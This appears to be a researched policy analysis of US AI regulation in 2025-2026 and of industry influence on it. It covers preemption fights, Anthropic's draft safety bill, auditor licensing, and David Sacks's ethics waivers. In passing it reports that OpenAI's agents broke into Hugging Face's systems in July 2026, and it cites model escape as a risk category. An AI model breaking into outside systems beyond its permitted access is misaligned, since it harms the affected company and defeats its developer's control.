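Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, their large tax and spending bill. The moratorium covered far more than the rules on frontier models that OpenAI and Google had complained about in March. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, it would have tied states' broadband money to compliance, and advocates for states' rights and children's online safety argued that it would harm consumers. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

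The vote margin probably overstates senators' dislike of preemption. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was still pressing for it in October. But supporters of the moratorium could not find even 50 votes, and Transformer expected later attempts to need 60. Congress then declined to add a similar freeze to the annual defence bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

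Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium displeased the White House. In October David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. This is the classic complaint, and it needs the same proof as any other allegation of capture. It also explains little of the states' legislation. More than 100 AI bills became law across 38 states in 2025, on subjects including deepfakes, data privacy and automated hiring, and a developer worried about catastrophic risk had no obvious reason to push for most of them.

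### What the president did without Congress

In November 2025 Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create a Justice Department unit solely to fight state AI laws. It also cut off federal broadband money, beyond what is needed to build networks, for any state with "onerous" AI rules. This revived, in a narrower form, a penalty that had helped to defeat the moratorium.

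The president cannot cancel a state law by order, as Lehane had acknowledged in his footnote, but he can make it expensive or unpleasant for a state to have one.

On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, an AI bill, and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, had proposed the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fell on developers earning at least $500 million a year, who would have had to publish a safety plan, report incidents to a state office within 15 days and, for popular chatbots that children were likely to use, publish a child protection plan. Employees who exposed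 problems would have gained a right to sue.

The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but did not advance in the Senate, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it. The letter very likely contributed to the bill's failure, since Republican leaders had little to gain from a quarrel with a Republican White House. These accounts do not connect the letter to a request from any company, and the bill's main duties resemble the public reporting that Anthropic wanted from all leading developers. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

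On 20 March the White House published recommendations for Congress, which Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026) calls the administration's most concrete statement yet. They proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt some state laws. Democratic representative Yvette Clarke told reporters the framework was "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", according to Common Dreams. That overstates the industry's role, because parts of the framework deal with censorship and political bias in AI. Trump had already taken up these issues, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not raise them in their March 2025 submissions. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said Congress was unlikely to pass the framework as written.

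Colorado is the clearest case of a state giving way. Its AI Act of 2024 was one of the broadest in the country. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may explain the change, but Polis had already voiced reservations when he signed the original act, and the legislature had postponed its start date in 2025.

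The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, then voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that it would give way even though Congress never said that it should. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would have to settle the question, and none had by late November.

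### The argument for one standard

Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In a debate on 1 December 2026, reported by Keith, he said that companies need consistent national rules and that preemption "for its own sake" is not the aim. He gave the example of online safety laws that require a service to verify its users' ages but restrict the personal information it can use to do so. States may also define AI products differently. He argued that small businesses would find compliance hardest and that some services might withdraw from the strictest states.

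The association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore holds only if state laws slow adoption, a federal law removes the delay, and faster adoption raises productivity and taxable income, all by roughly the amounts he assumes. If state laws barely slow adoption, nearly all of the saving disappears. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out most of the harm that a state law might prevent.

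Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Lehane's 781 were also proposals, and if the usual share fails, companies will have to comply with only about a ninth of the number that lobbyists often cite.

Fiefia and Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, disagreed. Fiefia said states had acted because Congress had not, and that they can try out different approaches for Congress to learn from. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest protections in state law and match them. In his view, a good enough federal law would then set a common standard, and courts could resolve any direct contradictions as they do in other fields.

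Schruers is right that contradictory rules are costly and that somebody has to resolve them. But his examples come from online safety and from businesses that use AI without developing it, while the leading House bill covers the few companies that train the largest models. Those companies can afford to comply with several states' rules. The case for a single standard is stronger for rules that apply to thousands of small firms, but the bill would leave those rules to the states.

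### The House bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The freeze would have left laws on the use of AI untouched. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

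Unlike OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, the draft would replace these laws with binding duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They would face outside audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

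Four days before the draft's release, a dozen congressional aides returned from a three-day trip to Austin, Texas. The ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of the Information Technology Industry Council, paid for the trip. The council is a trade group that lobbies for preemption. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the aides had tours, dinners and briefings with executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip, Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force. The trade group praised the draft soon after it appeared.

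The trip cannot explain much of the text, because 269 pages could not have been written in four days and Roll Call described the draft as long expected. Emmer, Lieu and Foushee were not among its six sponsors, although the subcommittee's lawyers may well have worked on it. The industry got three days of attention from people who would handle the bill later. That fits Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as help for busy offices better than the idea of lobbying as a purchase.

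Opponents had less direct access. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said the draft turned a floor for AI legislation into a ceiling. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court. They feared that companies would stretch the word "development" to cover laws on the use of AI as well.

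Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Fiefia's bill. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what they buy. Trahan's office published praise from nine organisations, not including the CCIA.

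On 19 November, after the midterm elections had given Democrats control of the next Congress, Trahan published a summary of a version with floor preemption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but keep those that protect people more. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico's reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

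A federal floor would give companies little of what they sought in 2025, because a developer would have to meet the federal rules and then any stricter ones in California or New York. Courts would also have to decide whether a state law that is stricter about audits but laxer about reporting counts as more protective overall. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

### How much the companies' pressure explains

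The executive branch gave the companies far more than Congress did. Besides campaigning against state laws, Trump signed an order in early June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. OpenAI had proposed 15 months earlier that companies accept voluntary testing in exchange for relief from state laws.

Trump would have favoured light regulation even without the companies' influence, but his turn against the states is harder to explain. In July 2025 his officials still said they respected prudent state laws, but by December the Justice Department had orders to form a unit solely to challenge state AI laws. In August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). But five states, including Texas and California, had by then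 passed significant AI laws, which would have annoyed the administration anyway. The companies probably made the White House act sooner and more forcefully. Comments and letters from EPIC and other opponents won no visible concessions.

Opponents did much better in Congress. The first proposal was a ten-year freeze on almost all state AI laws. It was followed by a three-year freeze on laws about AI development, and then by a proposal limited to three kinds of duty for the largest developers. Trahan now proposes to let stricter state laws stand. Each step moved away from the industry's request, whereas Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires movement toward what the industry wants.

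The companies failed in Congress but made gains in two states. Colorado weakened its law, and Utah has none on frontier models. If capture occurred anywhere in this campaign, it was in those states, and it was corrosive capture, in which rules are loosened or never made. But in Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI bill, even though the CCIA had testified against it at a hearing in March 2026 and asked him in May to veto it.

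## Laws that the companies drafted or helped to write

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had written and was showing to congressional offices. Anthropic had complained in 2025 about the lack of federal rules. The bill would create them, but it would also override several state laws. Drafting a bill is the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff had in mind. The draft is also better evidence than a lobbying report because it shows, clause by clause, what the company wanted.

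### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft grew out of the Advanced AI Framework, a policy paper that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The paper proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers then wanted to see these ideas as a bill. He said Anthropic shared the text with "a small number of congressional offices" already working on the subject, but he did not name them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

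Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would also have to use outside evaluators registered with the department. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the department.

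Under Anthropic's AI safety bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this leaves out other harms, such as fraud. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

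Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the core of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft also contains wording meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

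The draft is weaker than the June framework in several places and stronger in one.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Publish standards; explore licensing; perhaps rate evaluators and assign them at random | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | A range of options, including fines and bans on release, with court approval as one possible safeguard | Commerce must petition a federal court |
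| Internal use | Developers report on the risks | A court can also halt it |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which developers are covered; a possible role for agency rules | Almost no power to make rules |
| State law | Override only if federal rules match or exceed the framework's strongest measures | Override rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

Anthropic could reply that the framework presented licensing and the blocking powers only as options. But its condition for overriding state law was firm, and a bill with no standards for evaluators does not meet it. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, made this argument in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bores added that the draft was weaker than existing state laws in places, including on internal use and reporting deadlines.

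### The backlash and the reply

The criticism came mostly from people who want AI regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was among the mildest critics. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered, and he thought its terms on auditors' access to information were better than the FRONTIER Act's. But he thought it was weaker than that act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, and he was surprised that it did not require the government to license auditors.

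Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought that passing the bill would leave the public less protected than passing nothing. A state can now ask a court to order a company to stop something dangerous. Eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. On Calvin's reading, the draft would take this power from the states and leave only the federal route, which has a high threshold and where the judge would be instructed to consider the downsides of acting. He noted that the judge would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

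Cimino answered the critics within days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and said a revision would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but also to guard against abuse of the power. He conceded that the bar for using it could not be so high that nobody ever did. He said the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came directly from California law, but that it was probably time to look at them again.

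Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. He also said that the thresholds were too high to cover an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He is probably right about the threshold for blocking a model, since nobody died and the damage was far less than $1 billion. His claim is weaker for reporting, because Cimino said the draft would require a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

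The draft does not so far show capture, because officials have not adopted it. In early November it was still a private text and one of several proposals before Congress. Advocates and bloggers got Anthropic to change its position, and they could do so only because somebody leaked the draft. Had it stayed private, only a few congressional aides outside the company would have read it, and some of its clauses might have ended up in another bill with no sign of where they came from.

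### Licensed private auditors

Bullock's complaint about licensing concerns an idea that California has put into law. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under both laws, private bodies overseen by the state check AI companies.

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. Under that spring's version, the attorney general would designate private organisations, each with its own plan for judging whether a developer was managing its risks acceptably. A developer could choose to seek certification from one of them. The organisation would set technical requirements, test whether the developer met them and withdraw the certificate if the developer stopped meeting them. A certified developer would gain a defence in court if sued over injuries or property damage caused by its model. The 2025 text of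 AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also accept complaints about them.

A company would most want the defence in court, and this defence also makes the quality of the certifier matter. If a certificate has no legal force, a careless certifier only wastes money, but if the certificate carries weight in a lawsuit, someone injured by the model may lose the case because of that carelessness.

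Auditors have a reason to be lenient, because the companies they judge are also their customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab pays an auditor 10 a year and the auditor expects to keep the contract for five more years. A harsh report that loses the client then costs the auditor 50. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but this does not help much, because the lab can pay this year's fee in full and hire another auditor next year. Now suppose that the auditor needs a licence, which is worth 200 in work from all its clients. If the government revokes the licences of one lenient auditor in ten, leniency has an expected cost of 20, which is still less than the 50 lost with the client. Honest reports become more profitable than lenient ones only if the government revokes the licences of more than one lenient auditor in four.

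A licence therefore helps only if the government can tell when an auditor has been lenient. To do that, it needs some of the technical staff whose absence was the argument for private auditors. Taking the choice of auditor away from the lab is more reliable. Anthropic suggested in its framework that agencies could assign highly rated evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that the industry could pay them from a common fund. If the lab cannot choose next year's auditor, the 50 drops out of the calculation. Cimino said after the leak that the company was still thinking through ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

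### Where the idea came from

Jack Clark and the law professor Gillian Hadfield set out the best-known version of this scheme in a 2019 paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Clark was then OpenAI's policy director, and Hadfield advised the company. Clark co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and was working there when the two published the 2023 version, *Regulatory Markets*. They proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable accident rate, and license private regulators that can deliver them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator but could choose which one, so regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

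Dean Ball's 2025 framework would make certification voluntary and protect companies that opted in from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A later model statute with provisions for large AI developers carries the line "Draft Statute authored by Dean W. Ball". One of its thresholds for developers is at least 25 million monthly users in the United States.

One person co-wrote the original proposal while working for OpenAI and a later version while working for Anthropic, and both companies supported California's law seven years after the first paper. This does not show that either company wrote SB 813. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, promoted the bill in Sacramento. The bill closely resembles Ball's framework, since both offer legal protection in return for voluntary certification. But the two texts appeared within weeks of each other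 in spring 2025, so their order of publication cannot show who influenced whom. The FRONTIER Act uses another name for its private auditors, "independent verification organization", and defines them as licensed bodies (US House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Anthropic's own draft is harder to fit into this family. It would keep the private market that Clark and Hadfield proposed, in which labs choose and pay competing evaluators, but drop the government licence on which their scheme depended. Anthropic probably would not have dropped the licence if it had simply been carrying its co-founder's idea from one legislature to the next.

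### SB 53 and the RAISE Act, before and after

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law in 2025 after major changes. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had also written a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it afterward.

| Clause | SB 53 before signing | SB 53 as signed | RAISE before signing | RAISE as signed and amended |
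|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Absent in January 2025, added in July | Large developers must publish one | Required | Required |
| Outside audits | Added in July, to begin in 2030 | Removed | Yearly in the first text, dropped before the vote | None |
| Release of dangerous models | No ban | No ban | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | Absent in January, added in July | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
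| Largest fine | Changed with the drafts | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who bears most duties | No revenue threshold | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |

SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duties on developers after a panel of experts convened by Newsom had reported, and he credited the panel with shaping the text, according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Legislators removed the audit requirement early in September 2025, and Anthropic endorsed the bill soon afterwards.

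Anthropic wrote that the bill would hold every covered developer to standards that the leading labs had already adopted, and would stop developers from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to federal or European arrangements. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised the bill's "measure of legislative restraint".

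The companies were less supportive of the RAISE Act. In June 2025, after it passed, Clark complained that some key definitions were too broad or unclear to comply with, that a company might get no chance to correct a fault in its safety plan, and that minor technical violations could bring fines of millions of dollars. After Hochul's changes, the fines were a tenth of their original size and much of the text followed California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support in December, although both still wanted a federal law.

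These changes match Clark's complaints closely enough to suggest influence, and the loss of the ban on releasing dangerous models looks like corrosive capture. But Hochul also had her own reason for the changes. She presented the law as a common benchmark with California, and a governor who wants two large states to agree will usually adopt the text already in force. New York still departed from California's law by keeping its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and by creating an office to oversee developers.

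The companies' gains in California spread beyond the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found many provisions of the state frontier laws in the House discussion draft of June 2026. When critics objected to the thresholds in Anthropic's bill, Cimino could point out that they were already law in California, in an act that his company had endorsed. Wiener's 2025 compromise had become the standard for judging new proposals, even though the incidents of summer 2026 had since changed what legislators might have been willing to pass.

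### Why a company would write its own rules

One explanation is that the company wants safety rules, but ones it can live with. Such a company would support laws that make its existing practices mandatory and resist clauses that give officials open-ended power over it. Anthropic's record fits this explanation well. It backed SB 53, arguing that labs already did most of what the bill required. The LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* discusses a 2024 letter, attributed to the company, with a request that California concentrate on deterrence "rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under that approach, companies would decide how to prevent catastrophes and be punished if they caused them. The 2026 draft goes further than the letter, since it would let a court stop a model before anyone was harmed, though only under strict conditions.

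The other explanation, Stigler's, is that the company wants rules that burden its rivals. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The evidence that the companies want to keep out small firms is weak. Every law and draft discussed here exempts small developers, and the RAISE Act became easier on them as it moved through the legislative process. But a legal duty may weigh more on large rivals that do less safety work, and Anthropic said it wanted SB 53 to bind its competitors. A company would also want this if it feared that competition would force it to lower its own standards, so the endorsement is consistent with either motive.

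The draft's lack of licensing for auditors is better evidence that Anthropic did not mean to burden its rivals. If it had, it would have wanted demanding auditors whom no lab could choose for itself, but its draft would let each company hire a lenient one. Bullock asked whether Anthropic, which may trust itself to pick good auditors, also trusts OpenAI to do so.

Large technology companies seem to seek barriers of this kind seldom rather than never, though some people, including one of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, doubt that they do so at all. In 2021 Facebook campaigned for new internet regulation, and critics suspected that smaller platforms would find its proposals harder to comply with. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, which would have been a clear barrier.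 Less than two years later OpenAI was asking for voluntary testing and relief from state laws. Such a quick reversal suggests that the licensing proposal was not part of a campaign for barriers.

The companies also disagree about which rules they would accept. Massachusetts legislators have been considering an AI safety bill that Anthropic, Encode and another safety group support. OpenAI objected and recommended a requirement closer to one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Legislators who hear from both companies can compare their claims about what is feasible, which weakens the advantage either company would have as the only source.

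Neither explanation accounts well for the oddest parts of Anthropic's draft, which restrict the federal government more than they restrict any lab. The company had its own reasons to fear officials. The Trump administration barred it from Pentagon work in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A developer with that experience would want a single agency that has to prove its case to an independent judge, as the draft provides. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared the government's power over Anthropic more than the government's lack of power over everybody. Bullock thought that even somebody who took safety seriously might limit the government's powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly.

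Protection from arbitrary orders is legitimate to ask for, and it would protect Anthropic's rivals too. But a rule strict enough to restrain a hostile president would also limit what a careful one could do, and Anthropic chose how to balance those concerns when it had a great deal to lose from a strict regulator.

Anthropic may have more influence over bills it did not write. In late October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that three senators, including the Republican majority leader, had nearly agreed on a bill about the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not say what the disagreements were. The delay may have served the public if Anthropic wanted a stronger bill, but if it wanted a weaker one, a few private objections got it what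 its own public draft had not.

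## Investors and company staff who took government AI posts

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, several people who had invested in AI companies or worked for them became government officials. The most influential was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. The law firm Mintz's briefing *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan* (2025) calls him the lead architect of the administration's AI Action Plan.

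Sacks became known for his work at the payments company PayPal, alongside Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, and co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017. In 2024 he hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his home in San Francisco. After the election he agreed to join the administration as long as he could keep working at Craft. These details come from a November 2025 New York Times investigation, which the blogger JL (2025) reproduces in *White House AI/Crypto Tsar Accused of Self-Dealing Policy Advocacy*.

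### What the law forbids and how a waiver works

Section 208 of the US criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest. The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) covers giving advice as well as making decisions. It also treats some other parties' interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a business partner, an outside employer and any company with which the official is discussing a job. Because Sacks remained a general partner at Craft, the firm's investments counted as well as his personal ones. An official who wilfully breaks the law can go to prison for up to five years.

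The ban applies only to what the statute calls a "particular matter". Under federal ethics rules, this can be a contract with one company or a regulation aimed at one industry, but not a policy that affects the public at large, such as a change in income tax. Rules for cryptocurrencies or AI chip exports would normally count.

Officials can get an ethics waiver that exempts them from the ban. They must disclose the interest in advance, and the person who appointed them must decide in writing that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. For White House staff, the president has delegated this decision to the White House counsel, who is also a presidential appointee. The independent Office of Government Ethics gives advice but does not make the decision.

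The statute's test is looser for temporary officials on advisory committees. The appointing official only has to certify that the government's need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict of interest.

Sacks held his White House post as a special government employee, a temporary official who may serve at most 130 days a year. The current regulation applies the section 208 ban to such employees too (eCFR, *§ 2640.101 Purpose*). But unlike regular officials, they may accept pay from a private employer for time spent on government work, according to a letter to Sacks from Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats in Congress (Senator Warren's office, 2025). The government did not pay Sacks.

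### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks received two waivers. The first, an 11-page memo dated 5 March 2025, concerned cryptocurrency. In a passage quoted by The Lever, White House counsel David Warrington waived his conflicts of interest in matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Under that wording, Sacks could work on rules for the whole industry, but not on a contract for a company he part-owned. Trump had fired the Senate-confirmed director of the ethics office a month earlier.

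Sacks and Craft had by then sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was Sacks's own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). Sacks kept shares in private crypto companies, which are hard to sell. Warrington reasoned that these were too small a part of his wealth to matter. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren cited the waiver in putting the shares at less than 3.8 per cent of Sacks's investments, and asked the ethics office what his investments were worth in total.

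Her question exposes a weakness in the test, which measures a stake against the official's wealth and so makes a waiver easiest to get for the people with the most money in the industry. If an official has $500 million, to use an invented figure, then 3.8 per cent is $19 million, which most people would consider a substantial interest. By the same measure, a government engineer with $200,000 in shares of an AI company and little else would look far more conflicted. Taking wealth into account makes some sense, since a billionaire may care less about a given sum than an engineer does.

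The second waiver concerned AI. Axios (2025) reported that a White House memo posted online on 13 June 2025 showed Sacks selling his holdings in companies that build foundation models or run giant data centres, such as xAI and Meta. He also sold his Amazon holdings. The Times dates both waivers to March, so the second may have gone unpublished for more than two months.

According to the Times investigation, Sacks kept 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI and 20 were in crypto. Officials had listed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and classed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 companies had "AI" in their names. They listed Palantir, which advertises AI for automating decisions, as "software as a service". The White House wrote that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business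 "in any material way", but that many probably would.

The White House could also claim that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, more than 99 per cent of the holdings that might raise a conflict, because that percentage leaves out companies officials had already classified as harmless. The count of 449 shows how widely Sacks had invested in the industry but not how much he stood to gain. By 2025 almost every software company advertised some use of AI, many of the stakes may be tiny, and the filings do not give their value.

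Spreading the money across hundreds of companies does not remove the conflict either. An official who owns shares in one drone maker might want it to win a particular contract, while an official with stakes in hundreds of software companies has little reason to care which of them wins but benefits from anything that makes the whole industry grow. Waivers for matters of general applicability let officials work on policies that affect the whole industry.

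The clearest example is in crypto. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a price of $1. Craft owned 7.8 per cent of BitGo, a company that works with stablecoin issuers, and the stake would have been worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. BitGo celebrated the law on its website and filed to go public two months after it passed. Jessica Hoffman, a spokeswoman for Sacks, said that the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". That may be correct, but the law could still have raised BitGo's value by benefiting the whole industry.

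Sacks called the Times article a "nothing burger" and said he had already disproved its accusations in detail (Ha, 2025, *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*). On his podcast, All-In, he said that selling promising investments had cost him a lot of money. This is plausible because technology shares mostly rose after he took office, and special government employees cannot use the tax deferral that regular officials get when they sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest. The claim is hard to check because his filings do not include the sale dates.

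Sacks also said in his defence that the ethics office had approved his waivers, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). In the crypto waiver, however, Warrington wrote only that he had consulted the office and that the decision belonged to the White House. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance.

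### The 130 days

Before taking office, Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of the roughly 260 working days in a year is about 130, which left him no margin within the 130-day limit. Under the ethics office's guidance, any day on which an official does more than trivial government work counts towards the limit, wherever the official is, so a morning of White House calls from California would use up a day.

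Warren and her colleagues calculated that if Sacks had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July 2025. Craft said he was dividing his weeks to stay under it, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he worked as AI and crypto adviser. Neither published a list of those days. On 26 March 2026, about 14 months after he started, Sacks announced that he had used up his time. That would be possible if he averaged around two days a week, which is little time for someone credited with designing the president's AI policy.

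He stayed in government as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a federal advisory committee, and told Bloomberg that he would keep advancing Trump's AI framework, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Protos' *Trump crypto czar David Sacks exits role after 130 days* lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin among the council's members. Members of such committees can receive waivers under the looser test. That test is easier to defend when members only give advice, but Sacks's advice had been influential all along.

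In June, for example, the White House cut the voluntary review period for new frontier models to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft of Trump's order. Sacks praised the change because it allowed "our AI labs" to comply without delaying their models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). His praise does not show that he caused the change.

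### Whose interests his policies served

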